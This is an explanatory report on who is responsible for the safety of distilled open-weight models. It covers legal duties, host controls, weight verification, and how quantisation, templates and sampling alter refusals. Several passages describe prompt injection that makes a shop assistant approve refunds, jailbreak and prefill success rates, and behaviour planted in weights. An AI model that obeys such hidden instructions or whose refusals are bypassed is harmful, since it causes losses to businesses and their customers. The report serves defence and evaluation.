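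This is sound advice for a company that hosts its own model, since nobody else can do the work. It is more demanding for a small firm, which may have chosen an open model to save money and now has 30 types of risk to consider. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which wrote the guidance, both have a commercial interest in the spread of open models, because NVIDIA makes processors that run them and Microsoft hosts them. Help Net Security's account of the guidance deals mainly with what enterprises should do and leaves open how much a cloud platform should switch on by default. Later papers in the series will cover the systems and applications around a model.

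Some help with the testing followed on 1 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes Model Risk Bench, a free suite of tools that NVIDIA developed with Microsoft and other companies to find a model's weaknesses and check whether a fix has worked. Artificial Analysis uses the same risk definitions in a public safety index that tests how models respond to both harmful and legitimate requests. The index can help a deployer choose between models, but it can't replace testing the deployer's own copy.

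The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, instead assigns controls by role. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) defines a model provider as whoever develops, trains and distributes original or fine-tuned models. A company that fine-tunes a student model and passes the result to its subsidiaries may therefore be responsible for a developer's controls as well as a deployer's.

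### A completed table for one assistant

Suppose an online shop imports DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B into Bedrock to answer customers' questions. The assistant can look up orders and propose refunds. The shop can fill in the table as follows, with "Nobody" wherever no party has undertaken to provide the control:

| Control | Who holds it | What that means here |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and test the weights | Shop | Imports a repaired copy, records its version and tests it without the filter |
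| Secure the machines and serving software | AWS | Fixes faults and handles incidents in Bedrock itself |
| Filter messages and answers | Shop, with AWS's tool | Names the guardrail in every request and blocks requests that lack it |
| Keep unsafe reasoning from users | Shop | Removes the chain of thought before displaying the answer |
| Identify users | Shop | Requires a login before any order lookup |
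| Limit each user | Shop | Sets an hourly maximum of messages |
| Cap total use | AWS and shop | AWS's default limit is three running copies of the model |
| Log conversations | Shop | Keeps them long enough to investigate complaints |
| Detect misuse by one customer | Shop | Reviews accounts that trigger the filter repeatedly |
| Detect misuse across many AWS customers | **Nobody** | AWS may look for it but doesn't promise to |
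| Follow an attacker from one host to another | **Nobody** | Each host sees only its own traffic |
| Approve refunds | Shop | An employee confirms each one above a set amount |
| Repair the weights | Shop | Retrains the student or replaces it |
| Warn the shop of new flaws in the student | **Nobody** | The shop has to follow the research itself |
| Switch the assistant off | Shop; AWS can suspend the account | Staff must be able to take over at once |
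| Recall unsafe copies held by others | **Nobody** | The original student remains available to download |

The shop can limit the damage from the four gaps, though it can't fill them. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a message or attached document to make the assistant approve a refund. The safety company Gray Swan tested current models against such attacks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3 per cent of the time against the weakest model, NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and 2.3 per cent of the time against the best, Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

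If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance per attempt against the Nemotron model would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.943)^{1/15} \approx 0.17$$

Stopping an attacker after three attempts would then cut the overall chance of success from 94 to about 44 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure, and the shop's student model may be stronger or weaker than Nemotron. Even so, a rate limit alone won't make a vulnerable model safe. Limiting what the assistant can do protects the shop more. If the order tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders, and the refund tool only creates a request for an employee, an attacker who succeeds gains little.

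If the shop later moves the student to its own server to save money, it takes over the work in AWS's rows. It then has to patch the serving software, protect the machines and cap total use. It can keep renting AWS's filter through the separate call, but it will no longer have a host that could notice misuse of the model and suspend the account.

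## Who is legally and morally responsible

Several laws regulate the developers of large AI models, but most impose few duties on the developer of a small distilled one. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a teacher model's answers takes about one five-hundredth of the computation at which the European Union would normally recognise a new responsible party. The thresholds in California and New York are even higher. Most legal duties therefore fall on whoever puts the distilled model into a product. The other parties' obligations are largely a moral and political question, which AI companies argued about in public in July 2026.

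### What EU law asks of a model's developer

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product that contains a model. Whoever develops a general-purpose model and places it on the European market under their own name is the model's provider, even if the model is free and the developer has no office in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets this part of the Act, which it enforces. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

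The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language (or images or video from text) and its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations. For most language models, it estimates the training compute $C$ as

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. In one of its examples, a model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens comes to $1.7 \times 10^{23}$. Even a model the size of the smallest R1 student can therefore qualify.

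Free and open-source models are exempt from some of a provider's duties:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, including test results | Yes | No |
| Give information to companies that build the model into systems | Yes | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | Yes | No |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
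| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |

None of these duties sets a minimum standard for refusing harmful requests. Under this part of the Act, a developer can publish an exempt 8-billion-parameter student model without testing whether it refuses anything. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on the model's use, including at least its capabilities and limitations.

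The licence must also let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying, as DeepSeek's MIT licence does. The Commission rejects licences that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users, and Meta's Llama 3.1 licence has such a clause for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Meta therefore probably can't claim the exemption for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's claim is less certain for its two distilled models based on Llama than for its four based on Qwen.

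The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when more than $10^{25}$ operations were used to train them. Their providers must carry out adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. R1 appears to fall below this threshold. About 37 billion of its parameters are active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives roughly $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

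Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could remove a model from repositories and hosts, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. R1 and its distilled versions were on the market before August 2025, so their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mostly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

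### Whether the distiller becomes a provider

DeepSeek made its 8-billion-parameter student by altering a Meta model, so DeepSeek is a "downstream modifier" of Meta's model in the European Commission's terms. A modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

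Suppose the distiller fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens and the original developer pre-trained it on 15 trillion. The Commission's formula gives

$$C_{\text{distillation}} \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (10^{10}) = 4.8 \times 10^{20}$$

$$C_{\text{pre-training}} \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

A third of the second figure is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$, so the distiller falls short by a factor of 500. The assumed 10 billion tokens is realistic, because DeepSeek's 800,000 samples average about 5,400 tokens, and two to three passes through them total 9 to 13 billion. Meta reports roughly 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1.

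The parameter count is the same in both calculations, so the rule in effect compares token counts. DeepSeek would have had to fine-tune the student on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a third of $10^{23}$ as the threshold instead, and this student would still fall short by a factor of about 70.

These figures leave out the compute used to generate the teacher's samples. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the model's own parameters. Compute used to generate synthetic data counts only towards the systemic-risk threshold, and only if the data isn't public. In that case the developer must include the compute used for answers it discarded, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

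Including the compute used by the teacher model, R1, to generate the training set wouldn't change the result here. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so if R1 generated 50 billion tokens, that would add $3.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The total would still be more than fifty times too small.

But compute is only an indicator, and here it may conflict with the test it is meant to approximate. Distillation turned a raw model into one that solves half the problems on a difficult mathematics contest, which is arguably a significant change in capability. DeepSeek also published the result under its own name. However, the European Commission expects few modifiers to become providers at present, and its *General FAQ* describes the one-third threshold as though it were the whole test. A distiller can reasonably plan on the one-third rule, but should keep records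 of its training data and test results in case the Commission or a court gives more weight to capability. If the distiller did become a provider, its duties would cover only the modification.

The reasoning differs when one company makes both teacher and student. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run, including distillation, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) concludes that later training by the original provider never creates a new model. But Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had its own pre-training run, so it arguably counts as a separate model from its larger teacher. If a provider could cover teacher and student with one set of documents, these might hide differences in what the two models refuse.

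### What EU law leaves to repositories, hosts and deployers

The provider of a model is the person who uploads it, not the repository that stores it. A host that offers a model already on the EU market is probably not its provider either. But if a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, whoever builds it into a system for the EU market becomes the model's provider.

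A deployer's duties depend on how it uses the model. An online shop's assistant must tell customers that they are talking to software. An employer that uses the same student model to rank job applicants has a high-risk system, which is subject to much stricter rules. The EU has postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Under its draft guidance, the Commission would treat high-risk purposes as intended if a supplier markets a system for general use without excluding them.

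The AI Act doesn't set out who must compensate an injured person. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in that software. A business selling an assistant based on a free distilled model could therefore owe damages that it can't recover from the model's developer.

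### What American state laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, cover only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, about thirty times the estimate for R1. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a definition that New York took from California, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

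The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every developer of a covered model to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish how they assess catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so a large enough open-weight model is covered.

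New York's RAISE Act originally covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, removed this clause.

The original clause would not have covered the R1 students either, because R1 was not a frontier model under the act and fine-tuning them cost far too little. At the processor speed the European Commission uses in one of its examples, training the 8-billion-parameter student would take about 270 processor-hours, or roughly $800 at $3 an hour. Removing the clause matters for much larger students. At the same price, $5 million buys about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so the original act could have covered a frontier model's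 students if they took between $3 \times 10^{24}$ and $10^{26}$ operations to train, but the amended act doesn't cover them.

The amended text adds the compute for fine-tuning to that of the original training run. The definition of a frontier developer seems to require that the person used that much compute themselves, which would exclude anyone who only slightly modifies a frontier model, although the fine-tuning provision could be read as covering them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the act does not cover companies that only host, deploy or build on other companies' models.

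Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Injured people can't sue under the act, but it preserves their rights under other laws. A developer can argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

Anyone checking whether Illinois's SB 315 or the proposed FRONTIER Act covers a distilled model should look for the compute threshold, the rule on whose compute counts towards it, and any clause on distillation. They should check the latest text, since New York's law had a distillation clause when it was first signed, but an amendment removed it.

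### China's rules for services and for published weights

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have been in force since August 2023. They cover anyone who offers generated text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They don't cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

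The company that runs the service is responsible for the generated content as its producer. If the company finds illegal content, it has to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the company has to warn the user or restrict or end their access. If the service could influence public opinion, it also needs a security assessment, and the company has to register its algorithms.

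DeepSeek therefore has these duties for its public chat service. The measures contain no separate rule for publishing weights, so much of that decision depends on the company's release policy. A Chinese hospital that runs the 8-billion-parameter distilled model only for its staff falls outside the measures, but would probably come under them if it opened the model to the public.

For that student, the rules work out roughly as follows:

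| Party | EU AI Act | California and New York | China's service rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Provider of the starting model | Starting model used too little compute | Apply only to a public service in China |
| DeepSeek | Probably not a new provider, though its effect on capability leaves room for argument | Student used too little compute | Apply to its own public service |
| Host | Probably not the model's provider | Not covered | Apply if it serves the public in China |
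| Deployer | Duties depend on the use | Not covered | Apply if it serves the public in China |

Before somebody puts the student into a product, none of these parties has a clear legal duty to test whether it is safe.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 brought the moral question into American politics. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of stealing American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August the letter had 235 signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

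Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and considered those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon all profit when more people run open models. Companies with closed models benefit when governments scrutinise their open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, and other critics warn of regulatory capture, where safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't determine who should be responsible.

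### Developers, because nobody can undo a release

Both sides accept that releasing a model's weights limits what its developer can do afterward. The letter's signatories acknowledge that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei adds that it is very difficult to monitor how people use the weights or to apply guardrails to them. Only the developer can act before the weights are released, and its decisions affect every copy.

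The developer can also take some precautions more cheaply than anyone else. A well-known American test of negligence, from Judge Learned Hand in 1947, asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose a worst-case test costs $200,000 and would eliminate a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion loss. The expected saving is $1 million, so the developer should run the test. If 1,000 deployers each ran it instead, they would spend $200 million to learn the same thing. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any test whose result depends only on the weights.

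Opponents of holding developers responsible argue that a developer can't foresee every use, and that a criminal who trains away a model's refusals makes their own decision. If developers had to pay for every resulting harm, a university or small company could hardly risk publishing a model, while a very large company might. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open models in the United States would favour closed ones and let other countries take the lead in open models.

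That is a good argument against holding developers liable for every misuse, but a weaker one against holding them responsible for the release decision, including whether they tested the model after harmful fine-tuning, published the results and held the model back if the results were bad. Even a small developer can afford the simpler tests on an 8-billion-parameter student model. Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, so it might not cover such a student.

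### Deployers, because they choose the use

A model does nothing until somebody gives it a task, and the deployer decides whether that task is answering questions about deliveries or ranking job applicants. The deployer also knows who the users are, what tools the model can reach and what harm a mistake could do, and it profits from the product. The EU's rules on high-risk systems reflect this reasoning because they depend on a system's purpose. A deployer that let an untested student issue refunds would have little reason to blame DeepSeek for the losses.

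But a deployer can be held responsible only for what it could reasonably find out. Few developers publish safety results for their distilled models, and the EU's open-source exemption removes the duty to give technical information directly to companies that build on a model. A shop has no right to know how many refusals were in the training samples. It can test its own copy for refusals, but it can't be expected to run a worst-case biology test.

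Deployer responsibility also does little to prevent the most serious misuse. An attacker who downloads the distilled model and runs it privately is the deployer, and the threat of a fine for poor oversight won't deter them. Making deployers responsible works for negligence and accidents in ordinary products, but it adds little to the criminal law on deliberate attacks.

### Hosts, because they can see and stop abuse

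Hosts can compare traffic across customers and suspend accounts while misuse is happening, which a developer can't do for copies that others run. Hosts also earn money from each request and have the engineers to build filters. China's rules for public services already require whoever runs the service to act against users who break the law.

The case against holding hosts responsible for misuse is partly about privacy. To detect misuse, a host has to read or automatically scan conversations that may include medical records or trade secrets. A host that faced heavy penalties would also block too much legitimate work, and strict hosts would push some attackers to run small models privately, where nobody can see the misuse.

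These objections limit what a host should have to do, but they don't excuse it from acting on what it knows. A host that receives a credible report of an account producing phishing messages should investigate and, if the report is true, cut the account off. It should also turn content filters on by default, because customers who don't know about a filter can't make a considered choice to do without it. Stronger duties make more sense for a model the size of R1, which few people can run without a host.

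### Openness as a means of defence

The letter's signatories argue that publishing weights doesn't mainly create danger, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparably capable models to find weaknesses and rehearse their response. They add that closed models can also be stolen, misused or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. If this is right, a developer that withholds weights is also responsible for some harm, because it has left defenders worse equipped.

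Two examples support part of this. Hugging Face used open models to investigate the attack on its systems after closed models blocked the work. Outside researchers could test the models distilled from R1 because DeepSeek had published the weights.

The signatories also compare open models with open-source software, but the comparison has limits. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and publish a corrected version. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights this way, and a repair may reduce a failure without removing it. Users of either can ignore an update. Ignoring a software update mostly endangers the user, whereas an attacker keeps an unrepaired model on purpose, which endangers others.

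Amodei disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute. In cybersecurity, a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of learning about it, although many organisations take far longer.

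Whether openness helps therefore depends on the field and on how quickly defenders can act. The benefit to defenders is a good reason to publish models that are useful for software security and add little risk in biology, but it doesn't justify publishing one whose worst-case biology test found serious risk. Amodei wants pre-release tests to decide such cases. Tests can measure what an attacker might do with a model, but they are less useful for predicting how many defenders would use it, so somebody still has to weigh the risk against the benefit.

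### When a closed model is distilled without consent

The Next Web reports that the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's closed Fable model to build Kimi K3, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. This is an accusation, not a court finding. If it is true, the distillation directly harmed Anthropic's business, which gives the company another reason to want restrictions on Chinese open models.

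An earlier dispute shows how hard it can be to settle whether one model was distilled from another. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues later wrote that DeepSeek had not deliberately included synthetic data from OpenAI in pre-training, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. A model can therefore pick up another model's phrases without anyone intending to copy it. Records of accounts that sent millions of systematic requests would be much better evidence of deliberate copying than a similar writing style.

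The opposing sides agree more on this issue than on the others. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a common technique and want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction from closed models. Amodei supports such measures but also calls for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He argues that such distillation lets Chinese companies come within months of the leading American models despite having fewer advanced chips.

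A company that distils another developer's model without consent is still the developer of the student. It chose the samples and the starting model and decided to publish the weights, so it owes the public the same tests as any other developer. The teacher's developer made none of these choices and shouldn't have to answer for the student as if it had released that model.

A developer has some responsibility for unauthorized distillation that it could have prevented. If it keeps a model closed because the model is dangerous, it should guard against distillation in proportion to the danger, for example by limiting bulk requests and withholding the full chain of thought. A laboratory that stores dangerous viruses has a similar duty to lock them up, even though a thief would bear the main blame for stealing them.

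Once the company has good evidence of large-scale copying, it should also tell the authorities and major hosts which dangerous abilities the student model might have. It knows the teacher model better than anyone and already has the tests. It may be competing with the student's developer, so it should publish its evidence where it safely can, or let an independent evaluator check it.

This duty to warn matters because the law may not classify the student as dangerous. The EU doesn't count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total, and New York dropped its clause on distilled models. A student could therefore inherit abilities from a teacher trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations while its own total stays below every compute threshold.

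The dispute can affect deployers who have done nothing wrong, because sanctions could lead a host to withdraw the model at short notice. Before adopting a student model, deployers should ask its developer in writing which model wrote the training samples and whether that model's terms allowed this use. If the answer is unclear, they should have a second model tested and ready.

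## Checking and monitoring the model that is served

A developer usually tests its own weights on its own software. When a customer uses a hosted copy, the output depends on the host's weight file, which may be quantised, the serving software, the template that formats the conversation, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the token limit and any filters. A change to any of these can alter what the model refuses, even though its name stays the same. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024 and found that the outputs of 11 did not match those of the weights Meta had released.

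Anyone relying on a served model should first confirm which weights are running, because behavioural tests can't establish this. They should then compare the service with a trusted copy, test its safety on enough prompts, and keep monitoring it in use.

### Confirming which weights are running

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so a deployer can detect changes by comparing the hash of a download with the one the developer published. This is weak protection if the hash and the file come from the same page, because whoever replaced one could have replaced the other. A digital signature is stronger. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity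 of an unsigned model as an open risk.

A signature shows who published a file but not whether the model is safe, and it covers only that exact file. Quantising the weights changes the hash, so DeepSeek's signature on the original would not cover a third party's 8-bit copy. A deployer can verify the original and quantise it, or check the third party's file and signature separately. The record should also include hashes of the configuration, tokenizer and template files, because these affect the model's behaviour.

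Developers have often distributed models as Pickle files, which can run arbitrary code on the machine that loads them. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs warn that a repository's scan doesn't guarantee that a Pickle file is safe. A deployer should choose a Safetensors file instead, or first convert the Pickle file to that format on an isolated machine.

Customers of a managed endpoint never receive the file, so they can't hash it. They can ask the host to state the exact revision and quantisation in writing, and then compare outputs. Even a genuine, signed file may have behaviour planted in its weights that ordinary tests don't reveal.

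### Tracing a model's ancestry

Model cards can be wrong about what a model was built from. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit compares two models to find out whether their weights share an origin. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes how it works. The kit first compares the models' architectures, which settles many cases before it loads any weights. If the result is unclear, it takes five measurements from the weights:

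- the geometric relationships between the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens
- the distribution of the embeddings' sizes
- the values in the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes
- how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- the similarity of corresponding weights

The last of these is a cosine,

$$\cos(w, w') = \frac{w \cdot w'}{\|w\|\,\|w'\|}$$

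where $w$ and $w'$ are matching sets of weights from the two models. It is close to zero for models trained independently and close to one if fine-tuning has changed the weights only slightly. The kit combines the five measurements into a score from 0 to 1. It leaves out the tokenizer, because unrelated models often share one.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 of them related, and counted a score of 0.70 or more as a match. The kit classified 107 pairs correctly. The published precision and recall imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly linked one unrelated pair. Cisco attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers.

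For the R1 students, the kit should identify the starting model rather than the teacher, because the teacher contributed only text. The kit probably can't show whether a student started from the raw or the Instruct version of a model, because the two are closely related.

Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, examined whether traces of ancestry survive when another company retrains and republishes a model. The researchers work for Cisco and VAIL, a company that compares models by their behaviour, so they were testing their own methods. They studied NVIDIA's Nemotron family, whose members started from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own weights. For each Nemotron model, they found its nearest neighbours in a catalogue (15 of 184 models for Cisco's method, 100 of 1,159 for VAIL's) and counted how many were Qwen models. The table gives the average percentage,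 with the range for individual models in brackets:

| Nemotron models' starting weights | Qwen neighbours by weights (Cisco) | Qwen neighbours by behaviour (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9 (7–33) | 28.1 (0–54) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9 (7–33) | 20.4 (1–38) |
| Llama | 0.0 (0–0) | 3.9 (0–18) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0 | 14.9 |

Under both methods, the averages match the documented ancestry, but the ranges overlap too much for the share of Qwen neighbours to establish a single model's ancestry. Models built on Qwen and models built on NVIDIA's own weights have the same range when compared by weights, and at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen neighbours when compared by behaviour. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, because shared training data or a shared teacher can also make models alike.

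A model may be built on other companies' models, which its publisher's name does not show. NVIDIA built AceReason-Nemotron-7B from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student, which DeepSeek had built from an Alibaba model. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and banned them from acquiring third-party services developed using DeepSeek. An agency that checked only AceReason's publisher would not learn that the order might apply to the model.

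### How quantisation changes refusals

People who quantise a model often check only whether it still answers well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether that check is enough on 45 quantised versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten versions, measured answer quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a version of Llama-3.2-1B whose quality score rose by 8 points.

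| Format | Versions tested | Quality held but refusals fell | Rejected after all safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-, 6- and 5-bit GGUF | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-bit GGUF (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 3-bit GGUF (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2-bit GGUF (Q2_K) | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 |

GGUF is a file format common on laptops, and AWQ and GPTQ are methods of choosing how to round the weights. All three can be used to make 4-bit models, but they affect refusals very differently, so the number of bits per weight is a poor guide to safety.

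Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 4-bit quantization can raise or lower a model's compliance with harmful requests. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 per cent of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 per cent for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2 per cent of the time, up from 18.0 per cent for the original. A third model showed no significant change.

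To find the cause, Kaya isolated the rounding error $E$, the difference between the quantised weights and the originals $W$, and tested models with weights

$$W + sE$$

for values of $s$ from −1 to 2. Compliance changed almost in proportion to $s$, and reversing the sign of the error reversed the effect. Random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero. The particular pattern of rounding matters, so a result for one 4-bit version can't be carried over to another.

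Some apparent increases in compliance with unsafe requests come from incoherent output. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that a 4-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 77.6 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 56.7 per cent for the original. But 42 per cent of its responses were repetitive nonsense, up from 3 per cent. Qwen3-4B stayed coherent, and its compliance rose from 14.7 to 19.0 per cent. That is a difference of 13 prompts out of 300, which could be due to chance. Testers should therefore count incoherent replies separately.

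None of these studies tested an R1 student, so a deployer with a quantised student has to compare it with the 16-bit original. If refusals have fallen, a different quantisation method may be enough to restore them, and *Q-resafe* (2025) proposes a way to patch the quantised model's safety directly.

### Templates, settings and unfinished answers

A chat template turns a conversation into the single stream of text that the model receives, with markers showing who is speaking. A faulty template can stop a model from working properly even when its weights are intact. vLLM is a popular program for serving models, and its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a case. Moonshot AI's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls from 4,000 test requests to its Kimi K2 model, while the same model on vLLM produced 218.

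The main fault was a missing marker that opens the assistant's turn, which led the model to continue the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which the template then printed into the prompt as programming notation. After Moonshot corrected its template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. The weights had not changed, so a deployer should record the template's hash as well. The article doesn't measure refusals, but a model learns to refuse in correctly formatted conversations, so a broken template could plausibly affect refusals too.

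The test should also include the system prompt, because the toxicity of the 8-billion-parameter R1 student depends strongly on it. DeepSeek's model card advises against using a system prompt with R1 or its students. A deployer who puts safety rules in a system prompt is therefore running the model outside the recommended setup and needs to test the model with that prompt.

Sampling settings determine how the model picks each token from its probabilities. The main one is temperature, $T$. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the probability of choosing it is

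$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

so a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. An unlikely first sentence can change a refusal into an answer. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied the temperature and the random seed for four instruction-tuned models and found that the decision to refuse was highly unstable on 6.7 to 12.0 per cent of prompts. Moonshot traced a significant share of complaints about one Kimi model's benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it now enforces a temperature of 1.0 for reasoning on its own service.

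A token limit can stop a reasoning model before it reaches an answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that counting missing answers as safe would lower one model's unsafe rate to 140 of 1,200 prompts, or 11.7 per cent. If 300 of those prompts had no answer, the rate among completed answers would be 15.6 per cent. Test results therefore need to list missing answers separately. Raising the token limit later can also reveal unsafe answers that the model never reached during testing.

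### How much hosts differ

Moonshot publishes a comparison of companies that serve its open-weight models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host the same 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. One measure is how closely the host's model agrees with Moonshot's on when to call a tool. The other is the percentage of tool calls in the correct format. These results for Kimi K2 Thinking are from 15 November 2025:

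| Host | Agreement on when to call a tool | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | at least 73 | 100.0 |
| SiliconFlow | at least 73 | 99.0 |
| Google Vertex | at least 73 | 85.8 |
| Together | at least 73 | 84.6 |
| NovitaAI | 72.2 | 96.5 |
| Chutes | 68.1 | 83.1 |

Moonshot tested its own service repeatedly and set the pass mark at 73 because the results matched between runs only 76 per cent of the time. Without this baseline, ordinary randomness would have looked like a fault at every host. On an earlier Kimi model, the host Nebius scored 50.6 against a pass mark of 80.

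Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, but it has published half of the test requests, and anyone can rerun the comparison with EvalScope's public tool *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. The figures concern tool calls and don't show whether the hosts' copies differ in what they refuse. Some of the formatting errors probably arise because vLLM, unlike Moonshot's service, did not restrict the model to valid tool calls as it wrote.

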